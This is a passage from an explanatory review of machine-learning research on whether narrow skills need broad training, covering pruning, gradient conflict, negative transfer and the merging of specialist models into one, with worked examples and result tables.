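Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task to find out when a network needs broad data to learn a narrow skill. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, with 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for a subtask, which has its own fixed set of four task bits. The network has to learn which four they are and answer whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s (their parity). When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits.

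The 16-bit task is the narrow skill, and the four simple subtasks are its components. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mix of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the 16-bit task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though every example came from that task, compared with one in five in the mix.

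Parity is so hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still guesses right only half the time, so you can't tell from its error that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the simple subtasks replace one enormous search with four small ones.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer learns the four small parities and its second layer combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, even with the same number of parameters. But single-layer networks also learned the 16-bit task in 19 of 40 runs when training included the simple subtasks, so combining results across layers can't be the whole explanation.

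Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. Their broad data also contained only the components of the narrow skill. A legal model might need grammar and logic in the same way, but this result gives no reason to train it on unrelated subjects such as cooking.

Some useful breadth may not require human knowledge. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) pre-trains networks on data generated by computer programs. Networks without pre-training scored between 0 and 6% on four kinds of puzzle after practising each for 10,000 steps. A program chosen to help networks learn one collection of text also helped them learn other datasets, which the paper attributes to shared skills such as handling nested structures and keeping track of changes. However, the comparison with no pre-training favours pre-training, because the pre-trained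 networks had 60,000 extra steps.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If developers train a model broadly first, they may then want to remove what the job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues give efficiency as one motive and safety as another, because a narrow model may have fewer dangerous abilities. The obvious method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network, such as neurons (small units that each compute one number).

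Pruning is hard because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one skill often depends on many neurons. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping skills in separate neurons. A network may also need to represent more features than it has neurons, which would force features to share them.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one family's combined skill while removing the other's. They ranked neurons by how much deleting each one changed the loss on the wanted skill, then pruned the least important first. Briefly retraining the networks on the wanted skill repaired some of the damage. In many networks, part of the unwanted skill came back too, even after the heaviest pruning that still preserved the wanted skill. In others, the two skills separated cleanly. The result depended heavily on the random numbers each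 network started from.

A technique called group lasso regularisation gave better results. It continues training on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty for every neuron in use:

*training loss = error on the wanted skill + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons' weights)*

The size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons that each have weights of 3 and 4 have size 5, so together they add 10 to the sum. A single neuron with the same total of squares would add only √50, or about 7.1. The penalty therefore favours a few neurons with large weights over many with small ones, and it shrinks the weights of neurons that don't help with the wanted skill towards zero. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could prune the parity networks further, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

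Skills may be easier to separate in mixture-of-experts models. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes removing the experts that were important for mathematics but not for science or programming. The model's science and programming scores changed by less than 2 points, while its score on a mathematics competition fell from 77% to 67%, so it kept most of its mathematical ability. One possible reason, given in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), is that specialisation lies in particular neurons within and across experts, so whole experts are too coarse a unit.

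Much of what pruning removes may be spare capacity rather than unneeded knowledge. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), models matched their original performance with about half their experts removed, and the pattern was similar in every subject. The researchers used general text to choose which experts to keep, which could have hidden differences between subjects. But if a model can lose half its experts without performing worse, irrelevant knowledge is probably not crowding out much, contrary to Cassano's comparison with a full storage drive.

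### Pruning, distillation and starting afresh

Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making a small specialist. In their first test, the specialist had to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning a larger network that could recognise all ten digits took fewer examples than distilling it into a new small network or training one from scratch. Only pruning consistently produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that reached that accuracy.

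They then made small language models for predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python files. For a given size and amount of Python data, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch, and better than training one to imitate a larger Llama model. Group lasso was less useful here, because pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient.

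After enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The advantage of pruning therefore seems to come from starting with trained weights rather than from finding a "Python part" of the model. The experiment shows an efficient way to make a small model that is good at Python, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so they may be good at other things too.

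How well developers can make narrow systems from broad ones may depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of task-specific mechanisms, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's intelligence instead comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make.

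Their comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model, which is reasonable for a developer who can download one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) included it in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, used several methods to remove about half its parameters, and retrained each result on another 50 billion tokens. With every method, the pruned model beat a new model of the same size trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

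The result changed when the new model trained on all 250 billion tokens. It averaged 66.2% on eight tests, against 64.4% for a model pruned by removing whole layers. Removing individual weights kept a small lead, at 68.1% against 67.2% for the best method, but made the model no faster on the researchers' hardware. The benefit of pruning also shrank as more parameters were removed, and almost vanished at about 80%. This suggests that extracting a tiny specialist from a huge generalist may bring little benefit, although Xu and colleagues tested only general models.

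Training the larger model, removing layers and retraining the result also took about 60% more computation than the long run from scratch, by the usual estimate of training compute. But the larger model needs training only once, so producing two small models this way would take slightly less computation than two long runs from scratch, and each further model would increase the saving.

### Training on narrow data alone

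Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, directly tested how much broad initial training adds. They took general Qwen-2.5 models, already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and models of the same design with random parameters, then trained both kinds on millions of worked answers in either mathematics or programming.

The models without pre-training did surprisingly well. One with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and one with 7 billion scored 43% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Their pre-trained counterparts scored 8 to 20 points higher. Broad pre-training on 18 trillion tokens therefore helped, but less than one might expect. A brief pre-training stage that used less than 0.1% of the original compute closed up to 84% of the gap.

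In olympiad geometry, a model first trained on broader mathematics scored as well as one trained only on geometry, but no better. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models suggest extra points to add to a diagram and a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, looks for a proof. The engine also generated about 300 million training theorems from random diagrams. One model with 3.3 billion parameters was trained on these theorems from scratch, and another of the same size was first trained on public mathematics data. The second started with a lower loss, but the losses converged after 200 billion tokens, and the models performed equally well on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their suggestions differed somewhat, so the full system used both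 kinds of model and solved more problems.

Broad pre-training also brought no consistent improvement in predicting the next step in a business process, such as the approval of a travel request. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared adapted language models with networks trained from scratch on seven sets of company records. On most of the datasets, counting which step usually followed the current one matched or came close to models with billions of parameters.

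These results suggest that starting from a broad model mainly makes up for a shortage of narrow data. AlphaGeometry2's developers could generate as many theorems as they wanted, and the business processes were often simple enough to predict by counting. A hospital or law firm, however, has a limited supply of documents, and a model trained on them many times begins to memorise them.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* gives evidence that general data protects against this. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, mixed specialised text into pre-training as 1 to 5% of the total, then fine-tuned on the same text. In symbolic music, a model that had trained on the specialised text 33 times during pre-training memorised less in fine-tuning than a model that had never trained on it before. The mixed approach also reached the same loss on music with 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens. Mixing could backfire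 when there were only a few million tokens of specialised text, because the model then trained on them too many times. So the broad and narrow stages can overlap, and probably should when there is enough specialised text, but at least 95% of the pre-training data in these experiments was still general.

Hospital models are built in a similar way. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens of clinical records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. After fine-tuning on hospital tasks such as predicting readmissions, the 1-billion-parameter version beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. This specialist model succeeded, but about 89% of its pre-training text came from the internet.

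### What would refute this view

A narrow system in a language-based field would count against this view if it matched the best specialist made from a broad model, at a similar total cost, and its developers had used no broad model at any stage, even as a source of training data. One such system would show that breadth isn't always necessary, and successes across several fields would undermine the claim that a broad model is usually the best starting point.

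The geometry model trained from scratch comes closest to doing without a broad model, since its data came from a symbolic engine. But it works in a small formal language whose rules a program can apply perfectly, and no such program exists for law or medicine. The models that Hassid and colleagues trained without pre-training work in fields closer to ordinary language, but they performed worse than their pre-trained counterparts. They may also have learned from broad models indirectly, since Hassid and colleagues note that developers often distil the answers used in such training from other models.

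A better test would be to train a model on Lang1's clinical records alone. Those records contain 80 tokens for every parameter of the 1-billion-parameter version, which is a lot of text for a model that size. If the new model matched Lang1 on hospital tasks, the internet text Lang1 also trained on would have been unnecessary.

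## Does learning many tasks together make a model worse at each?

Training on several tasks at once can help a model learn one of them, an effect called positive transfer. For example, Michaud and colleagues' networks learned the 16-bit parity task only when their training data also contained its four simpler components. When the other tasks make a model worse at a task, researchers call it negative transfer.

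A generalist with the same training budget as a specialist may do worse just because it trains less on each task. Negative transfer is a separate problem that would remain even if the generalist trained on each task as much as the specialist did. Researchers have blamed it on gradient conflict, models that are too small and unbalanced data. The cause matters because a developer can rebalance data almost for free, while a larger model costs more to train and run.

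### Two tasks, one step

Suppose a model has two parameters and learns two tasks. At each step, training works out which way each task would move the parameters to reduce its own error fastest. (This is the task's gradient with its sign reversed, which makes no difference to what follows.) Say these directions are:

*g₁ = (2, 0)*

*g₂ = (−1, 1)*

Task 1 would raise the first parameter, while task 2 would lower it and raise the second. We can estimate how much a small step helps a task by multiplying the step by the task's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. A positive total means the error falls.

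Ordinary joint training adds the two tasks' directions, (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and moves along (1, 1). The dot product of task 1's direction with this step is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so task 1's error falls. For task 2 the dot product is −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0, so its error stays the same to first order, an approximation that holds for very small steps.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that they are more than 90 degrees apart. Here the cosine is −2 ÷ (2 × √2), or about −0.71, and the angle is 135 degrees. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

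*g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ ÷ |g₂|²) g₂ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)*

*g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ ÷ |g₁|²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ½ (2, 0) = (0, 1)*

The new step is the sum of these, (1, 2). It helps task 1 by 2, as before, and now helps task 2 by 1.

Following the plain sum of conflicting gradients still reduces the total error, so Yu and colleagues don't consider conflict harmful on its own. They expect harm when two other conditions also hold. One is that the gradients differ greatly in size. If g₁ were (20, 0), the sum would be (19, 1) and task 2's total would be −18, so each step would make the model worse at task 2.

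The other condition is high curvature, which makes a step reduce error less than the gradient predicts. Suppose both tasks' errors have a curvature of 10 and the step is (0.1, 0.1). The gradients predict that task 1's error will fall by 0.2 and task 2's won't change. Curvature adds ½ × 10 × 0.02 = 0.1 to each, so task 1's error falls by only 0.1, task 2's rises by 0.1, and the total stays the same.

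In one set of reinforcement learning tasks, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points over earlier methods. But when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it removes both entirely. In the earlier one-parameter example, where one task's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the other's at θ = −1, this happens everywhere between those values. PCGrad would stop wherever it entered that range, although the average loss is lowest at 0. Yu and colleagues think exactly opposite gradients are unlikely in practice, because each training step uses a random sample of the data.

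With more than two tasks, PCGrad's result also depends on the order in which it compares them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad needs a random order to work well, and takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Tuned weights do as well

The PCGrad step in the example, (1, 2), equals 1.5 × g₁ + 2 × g₂. A developer could have taken the same step without PCGrad by giving task 2 a third more weight than task 1. But PCGrad recalculates the weights at every step, while a developer usually fixes them in advance.

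In 2022 two groups tested whether methods like PCGrad are worth using. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran large experiments on language and vision tasks. None of the methods they tested improved on the results they could get from ordinary training with a weighted average of the task losses.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further and gave every task the same weight. They added only standard regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and other common techniques for stabilising training. On image benchmarks with between 2 and 40 tasks, and in reinforcement learning, no special method consistently beat this approach. They suggest that the special methods had seemed to work because they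 also regularise the model. Several earlier papers had also reported scores on validation data rather than separate test data, which makes overfitting easier.

Simply summing the task losses also takes less memory and time, because it needs only one gradient however many tasks there are. Most of the special methods need a separate gradient for each task, so their memory use and running time grow with the number of tasks.

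These results weaken the idea that gradient conflict is the main obstacle to joint training, which is also the condition on which Liao and colleagues base their Average Trap. If conflict were the main obstacle, methods that remove it should have had a clear advantage. A well-tuned generalist could still perform worse than a set of specialists, though, and Kurin and colleagues cite studies that disagree about whether it does.

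Conflict between tasks may even do some good. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, say its role in negative transfer is still debated. When they replaced the most conflicted shared layers of a vision model with separate layers for each task, the model overfitted. This is consistent with an earlier suggestion, which they cite, that conflict can act as regularisation, presumably by keeping the shared parameters from being shaped entirely by one task's training examples.

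### Unbalanced data

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, found a clear case of negative transfer. The study trained small networks to use an alloy's composition to predict its electrical resistivity, its hardness and whether it can form a glass-like (amorphous) solid. The data covered 52,388 alloys for resistivity but only 800 for hardness and 840 for glass formation.

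Kang scored predictions of resistivity and hardness by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. Separate networks scored 0.897 on resistivity and 0.832 on hardness, while one joint network scored 0.844 and 0.694. The joint network did better on glass formation, finding 72% of the alloys that form glasses, compared with 62% for the separate network.

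Learning resistivity first didn't help a network learn hardness, even though all three properties depend on the atoms in the alloy. A network that learned resistivity and then hardness scored 0.860 on hardness, and one that learned only hardness scored 0.868, which was not a significant difference. The cosines between the tasks' gradients averaged almost exactly zero, so the tasks were unrelated rather than opposed.

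To test whether the imbalance was to blame, Kang removed resistivity examples and trained the joint network again:

| Resistivity examples | Joint network's R² on hardness |
|---|---|
| 52,388 | 0.668 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 1,000 | 0.830 |

With 5,000 resistivity examples, the joint network predicted hardness at least as well as the specialist. Kang concludes that imbalance was the main cause of the negative transfer, and the table supports this.

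Kang also blames gradient conflict, because PCGrad raised the joint network's hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855 in another experiment. That explanation is hard to reconcile with gradient cosines near zero. A simpler one is that PCGrad changed the balance between the tasks, as it did in the two-parameter example. The resistivity score fell from 0.874 to 0.852 at the same time, as one would expect if PCGrad had shifted weight from resistivity to hardness.

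Joint training also hurt resistivity, even though nearly all the data was for that task. The weights seem to be responsible here too. To make up for the shortage of hardness examples, Kang had multiplied their errors by 65, which made training unstable. With a multiplier of 10, resistivity recovered from 0.844 to 0.874. A method that adjusts the weights during training and gives more weight to rare values raised it to 0.894, almost the specialist's score. Hardness reached only 0.789 with that method, so a developer might still have to choose which task to favour.

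These networks had only 21 inputs and at most 128 units in a layer, so the results are weak evidence about language models. But they show how easily researchers comparing models can blame generality for worse performance that poor weighting caused.

### Too little capacity

If a generalist does worse because it is too small for all its tasks, the gap between it and specialists should shrink as it grows. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this with embedding models. These models turn an image, video or piece of text into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find related items by looking for similar lists.

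The group, mostly at Meta, started with three general models. Two were ordinary ("dense") models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the third was a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They trained three models from each: a specialist in classifying images, a specialist in retrieving them, and a generalist trained on the full mixture of image, video and document tasks. Every model used the same training settings and went through its own training data once, so the generalists had roughly as much training on images as the specialists, plus a great deal of training on other things.

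The specialists won every comparison, but by less in the larger models:

| Starting model | Specialists' average score | Generalist's average score | Gap in classification | Gap in retrieval | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, dense | 66.9 | 63.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion, dense | 70.5 | 68.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 35 billion, mixture of experts | 66.9 | 65.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

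The largest model has more parameters than the smallest but does a similar amount of computation for each token. Specialists made from the two models had almost identical average scores, but the generalist made from the largest model scored 1.9 points higher than the one made from the smallest. One would expect this difference if learning more tasks requires more parameters.

Cui and colleagues also looked for gradient conflict by comparing ten task categories in pairs. They scored each pair as the negative of the cosine between its gradients, or as zero if the cosine was positive, so a score of 1 would mean exactly opposite gradients. The average score was 0.020 and the highest was 0.112. They conclude that the generalists fell behind mainly because of limited capacity rather than competition between gradients.

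The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most of it concerns gradients on the model's output, which describe how that final list of numbers should change to improve each task. Tasks that need similar changes to the output could still need conflicting changes to the parameters that produce it. The group measured conflict on one set of shared parameters, those of the router that assigns tokens to experts, and found even less there (0.003 on average). But the router is a small part of the model, and the paper gives no such figure for the rest.

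Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. They added a penalty that pushed conflicting tasks towards different experts, and the overall score rose only from 69.5 to 69.8. If conflict between tasks had been lowering the score much, separating them should have raised it more.

The size comparison covers only three models. One is a mixture of experts, which separates tasks as well as adding capacity, so either could explain its small gap between specialist and generalist. The gap also shrank with size in the two dense models, which avoid this problem, but nearly all of that change came from classification. In retrieval, the gap fell only from 1.9 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.7 at 9 billion, so greater size may not remove every loss.

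Malaquias Junior and colleagues, by contrast, found in their Portuguese experiments that the legal specialist's advantage grew with model size. But they measured that advantage in training compute, while Cui and colleagues compared scores after similar training, so both findings could be right.

Languages are the longest-studied case. As a model of fixed size learns more languages, it at first gets better at those with little training text, because it can apply what it learned from related languages. Beyond some point, its average performance across languages declines. Researchers call this decline the curse of multilinguality, and using a larger model can reduce it. The Google translation model that Drexler cited seems to have been large enough for the languages it covered.

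Adding a new kind of input can also make a model worse at its original tasks. Cui and colleagues note that Qwen's embedding model for images and text does worse on a standard text benchmark than Qwen's text-only version.

### Sharing some parts and separating others

A mixture of experts lets a model share some parameters between tasks while keeping others separate. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) used this design in *One Model for All Tasks* to build ScaleZero, an agent that learns to play video games. ScaleZero learns a model of how each game responds to its moves and uses that model to plan ahead.

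Pu and colleagues first trained an ordinary dense model on eight Atari games together. It mastered simple games such as Pong, but its performance on harder ones such as Seaquest improved for a while and then collapsed. During the collapse, a growing share of its neurons stopped responding to any input, which left the model less able to learn. They think the gradients from the simpler games had overwhelmed those from the harder ones.

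The researchers then tried several remedies. Telling the model which game it was playing sped up learning on easy games but had little lasting benefit on hard ones. Correcting the gradients made each training step about 40% slower and helped only on some games. Replacing parts of the network with a mixture of experts gave the largest and most consistent improvement.

Each expert layer in ScaleZero has eight experts, of which the router picks one for each token, and a ninth, shared expert that processes every token. When Pu and colleagues measured the worst conflict between any two games, they found most of it in the shared expert and almost none in the other eight. This is partly due to how they measured it, because if two games use different experts, each has a gradient of zero on the other's expert and no conflict can appear there. But the result also shows that the router sent competing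 games to different experts, which was not guaranteed.

Pu and colleagues included the shared expert to provide general knowledge and keep training stable. We would expect conflicts between games there because it has to serve every game, but those conflicts don't show that it is a flaw, since it is also where the model can learn what the games have in common.

On the full set of 26 Atari games, they compared one ScaleZero agent with 26 specialists, each trained on a single game. Scores are relative to human performance, with 1 as the human level:

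| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 26 specialists | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One dense generalist | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One mixture-of-experts generalist (ScaleZero) | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The mixture of experts removed the generalist's disadvantage on the mean but not on the median. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower median to a few games that are unusually hard to explore. ScaleZero's higher mean doesn't imply that it did better on most games, because a few large gains can raise a mean.

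ScaleZero has 366 million parameters, about eight times as many as each specialist, although the 26 specialists together have about three times as many as ScaleZero. Training it took about six days on eight graphics processors, or 48 processor-days, compared with about eight processor-days for all the specialists together. So on these games the generalist roughly matched the specialists' mean score but used about six times as much processor time on the same kind of hardware, which is a substantial penalty for generality.

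### Learning in stages

The training method also affects how well a model learns several tasks together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in mathematics, science, logic and programming. Some versions learned all four subjects from mixed data, and others learned one subject after another.

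| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% | n/a |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% | +7.4% |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% | +12.6% |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% | +24.9% |

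The last column averages the changes relative to each starting score, which can make them look larger than they are. Logic fell from 31% to 9% under staged supervised training, a relative drop of 71%, which accounts for most of the −23.1%. The other three scores fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Still, every subject got worse under staged supervised training and better under all the other methods.

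The collapse happened because, in staged training, later subjects overwrote what the model had already learned, which researchers call forgetting. A lack of capacity can't explain it, because the same model improved in all four subjects when it learned them from mixed data. Mixing the data prevents forgetting because the model keeps training on every subject.

Training on a single subject had similar effects on the others. Supervised training in mathematics raised the mathematics score by 2.4 points but cut the logic score from 31% to 15%. Reinforcement learning in mathematics raised scores by 3.6 points in mathematics, 7.6 in science and 2 in logic. On average across the four subjects, supervised training raised scores in the target subject by 4 points and lowered them in the others by 5.1, while reinforcement learning raised them by 6.8 in the target subject and 2.3 in the others.

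To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared how each kind of training had changed the model's parameters. The changes from reinforcement learning in different subjects were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines of around 0.00001. Changes from supervised training overlapped much more, with cosines of at least 0.1 in magnitude. Some, such as those for mathematics and programming, pointed in opposite directions.

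Supervised training also moved the parameters about 250 times as far as reinforcement learning did. The size of the changes may matter more than the angle between them. A very small change is unlikely to disturb other skills much, whatever its direction, and small, scattered changes to billions of parameters will usually be close to orthogonal anyway. Many of the supervised changes pointed in similar directions, which isn't conflict as Yu and colleagues define it.

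Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning changes so little partly because the model learns from its own answers, so it doesn't have to adopt the style and habits of whoever wrote the worked examples.

The second is how the method, called GRPO, scores answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO rates each one against the group's average. Suppose two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other two are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.5, and so is the spread of the rewards. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives the right answers ratings of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Because these ratings add up to zero, anything all four answers share, such as their language or general format, cancels out of the gradient, and training acts only on their differences.

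From this, Zhu and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much two tasks can interfere, measured by multiplying their gradients together as in the two-parameter example. For supervised training, the bound depends on the full size of the gradients, which they measured at about 7, giving a bound of about 50. For reinforcement learning, it depends only on how much the gradients vary within a group of answers, which was about 0.01, giving a bound of about 0.0001. Actual interference could be lower than either bound. Even if reinforcement learning interferes less in practice, it could still damage a skill that depends on a few sensitive parameters.

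None of the figures so far compares the model with specialists. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison in further experiments, which trained all the parameters and added a model with 7 billion. They gave each model six tests in the same four subjects. The numbers below are the average differences, in percentage points, between a model trained on all four subjects and specialists trained by the same method:

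| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, mixed | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Supervised, in stages | −13.8 | −15.4 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | +1.0 | +1.1 |

Models trained on all the data mixed together scored within a point of the specialists on average, sometimes above and sometimes below. Differences this small could be chance, since the margins of error in the first experiments were often between 1 and 3 points. Staged supervised training again did far worse than anything else, and the larger model did no better at it than the smaller one, which is further evidence that forgetting isn't mainly a problem of capacity. Zhu and colleagues also use the near-orthogonal changes to argue that developers can train specialists separately and then merge them.

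These experiments cover a narrow range. Both models belong to the same family and had already learned to reason step by step before this training. All four subjects reward careful reasoning and have answers that a program can check, so they probably have more in common than, say, contract law and chest scans. A model might learn these four together with almost no loss in performance and still do worse when learning less similar tasks together.

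## Can the skills of several specialists be combined in one model?

Zhu and colleagues suggested training specialists separately and merging them afterwards, and several developers of large models already do something similar. They train a copy of one shared model for each skill, then combine the skills in a single model, a step called consolidation. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 combines more than ten specialists this way and Kimi K3 combines nine.

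Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process in detail for Solar Open 2, a Korean mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters, about 15 billion of them active at a time. Upstage first gave one model general training, including reinforcement learning on a broad set of mostly scientific and mathematical tasks. It then made twelve specialists from that model, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Three specialise in reasoning, five in working with tools (such as search or programming), and four in behaviour, such as following instructions and answering safely. Finally, Upstage trained a single model to imitate all twelve.

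### Why train them apart?

One long training run on everything would be simpler, so the practice of training specialists separately and then combining them suggests that developers expect joint training to have drawbacks. They also want a single product. Upstage calls a specialist "neither balanced nor deployable alone", and Gao and colleagues note that running many specialised models is often too expensive.

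But convenience could also explain the practice. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, point out that developers can work on each specialist's rewards and training methods independently and with small models. A company might therefore train specialists separately even if joint training did no harm.

Direct comparisons disagree about whether a combined model performs worse than specialists. Gao and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 25.7 on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. They used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in each subject, and the three specialists averaged 32.4 when each was tested in its own subject. Reinforcement learning on all three subjects together produced a model that averaged 29.0 and scored below the specialist in every subject.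 Some of that gap could come from the joint model getting less practice in each subject rather than from interference between subjects.

Park and colleagues got the opposite result with four kinds of logic and number puzzle. They trained four separate 8-billion-parameter models for 150 updates each, and one joint model for 300 updates on an equal mix of the puzzles. The joint model practised each puzzle about half as much, but it averaged 47.7, compared with 41.8 for the separate models, and did better on all four puzzles. These scores are averages over five points in training, so they reflect how fast a model learned as well as how well it finished, and the joint model had more updates in total than each separate model. Still, joint training seems to have helped here, perhaps because the puzzles have more in common than a long mathematical proof and a short formatting instruction do.

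### Three ways to combine specialists

The cheapest method is to average the specialists' parameters, which requires no further training. If θₛ is the shared starting model and φ₁ to φ_K are the specialists made from it, the combined model is:

*θ = (θₛ + φ₁ + … + φ_K) ÷ (K + 1)*

With six specialists, the combined model receives only a seventh of the change that each specialist made. A variant called task arithmetic adds up the changes and multiplies the total by a number the developer chooses, so the combined model can receive a larger share of each change.

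Another method is to train the combined model, or student, on the specialists' answers. Each specialist answers many questions in its field, the developer usually discards the wrong answers, and the student learns from the rest by supervised fine-tuning. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 used specialists' answers in this way. The weakness is that the student only practises continuing text that a specialist wrote, so when it later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a point that its training never covered.

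Multi-teacher on-policy distillation avoids this problem by training the student on answers it writes itself, which is what "on-policy" means. For example, the student writes an answer to a medical question. At each position in the answer, the medical specialist computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then shifts the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. For a programming question, the programming specialist would compute the probabilities instead.

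The loss at one position is a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*loss = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))*

Here p(v) is the probability that the student gives token *v*, and q(v) is the probability that the specialist gives it. Suppose the next word must be "valid" or "invalid". The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the specialist gives "valid" 90% and "invalid" 10%. The loss is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 80% for "valid" and 20% for "invalid", the loss falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

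This gives the student much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which might provide one reward for an answer thousands of tokens long. It also trains the student to match its teachers, not to beat them. Upstage accepted this limit rather than add a reward for correct answers, because that reward would have required several attempts at each question and the specialists had already learned from such rewards.

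The method requires a lot of memory. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so the full set of probabilities for a small batch of text takes up about 26 gigabytes. Upstage instead sends a compressed internal result from the specialist, 48 times smaller, and the student's software rebuilds the probabilities from it piece by piece. The twelve specialists are also too large to fit on the graphics processors together, so Upstage keeps them in ordinary memory and loads them in turn. Only one specialist needs to process each answer, so the computation spent on teaching doesn't grow with the number of specialists.

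### Six specialists, one model

Upstage's main results compare Solar Open 2 with other developers' models, so they don't measure how much of each specialist's skill it kept. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared a combined model with the specialists it was made from. The group, led from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, started with a mixture-of-experts model of 35 billion parameters and made six specialists from it by large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The combined model is the same size as each specialist.

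| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model | Share of the specialist's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 | 97% |
| Perception (images and video) | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 | 155% |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 | 84% |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 | 90% |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 | 92% |
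| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 | 85% |
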